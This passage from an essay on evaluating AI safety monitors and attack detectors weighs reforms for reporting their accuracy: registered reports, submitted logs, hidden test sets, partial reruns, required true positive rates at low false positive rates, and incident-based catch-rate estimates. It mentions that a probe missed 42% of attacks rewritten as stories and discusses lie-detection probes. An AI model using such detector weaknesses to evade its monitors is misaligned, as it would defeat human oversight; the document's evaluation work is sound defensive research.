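Security reasons for withholding results apply much less to the figures a reader needs most. A true positive rate at a stated false positive rate, with the number of cases behind each, gives an attacker little help. Results by type of attack are riskier to publish. When Kramár and colleagues reported that their probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, they revealed a weakness to attackers as well as to other researchers. A lab could publish the overall rates and give the breakdown to its auditor and regulator in confidence. If it withholds even the overall rates, the reason is more likely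 to be embarrassment or competition than security.

### Reforms and the faults they would fix

Registered reports address selective reporting, and in psychology they have far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. A detector team would submit its test data, threshold rule, baselines and main measure for review before running the test. The main obstacle is that review can take months, and the model under test may be obsolete by then. A lab could get much of the benefit by filing a dated plan with its auditor before each test. Neither approach would correct bad labels in the test data, because a team can commit in advance to a flawed test.

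Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a lighter check, in which authors submit the logs of the experiments behind their claims and reviewers compare them with the paper. Most researchers already keep such logs, and sharing them rarely exposes private data. This would make it harder to report a number that no experiment produced. It would do less to stop authors from testing 20 detectors and reporting only the best, since they would not have to submit logs for the other 19.

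Hidden test sets stop teams from tuning a detector to the test, provided the organisers limit how often each team can submit. They work well for choosing between detectors, as in the July lie-detection contest. But outsiders can't check hidden labels, and Hicsonmez and colleagues have seen teams raise their scores on hidden benchmarks with processing tricks that the teams' papers hardly mention. The organisers should therefore run the submitted code themselves and release the data after the contest.

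Independent reruns catch errors in code and reporting, but a full rerun is expensive and few people volunteer to do one. The 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility challenge covered only 173 of 1,427 accepted papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that a reviewer rerun only the last step, the code that turns a detector's outputs into the published figures. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. This check would not reveal leakage or forged outputs. It might have exposed the faulty threshold in the lie-detection probe, but only if the reviewer had also read the code.

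Requiring labs to report a TPR at a low FPR would fix the most common omission with the least effort. Labs have plenty of harmless traffic, so they can measure an FPR of 0.01% far more easily than a university team can. A regulator could ask for both rates at the threshold the lab uses, with the same supporting details that a lab needs from a paper. Even where the TPR comes from artificial cases, these figures would show how many false alarms the lab accepts to reach it. They would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. The control standards due in January would be a good place for this requirement.

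Incident-based checks address unfamiliar data, which the other reforms largely do not. After a real failure, the lab would run its monitors on the records from before anyone noticed it and report whether they raised an alarm. These tests are clearly realistic because they use the cases that matter, but there are too few incidents to measure a monitor's catch rate precisely. A monitor that caught nine of ten incidents could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

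A lab will overestimate its monitor's catch rate if it counts incidents it learned of only from the monitor, since the monitor caught all of those. It should count only incidents that came to light another way, such as through a customer complaint or an outside audit. If the monitor had flagged 12 of 20 such incidents, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Adding 80 incidents that only the monitor found would raise the apparent rate to 92%.
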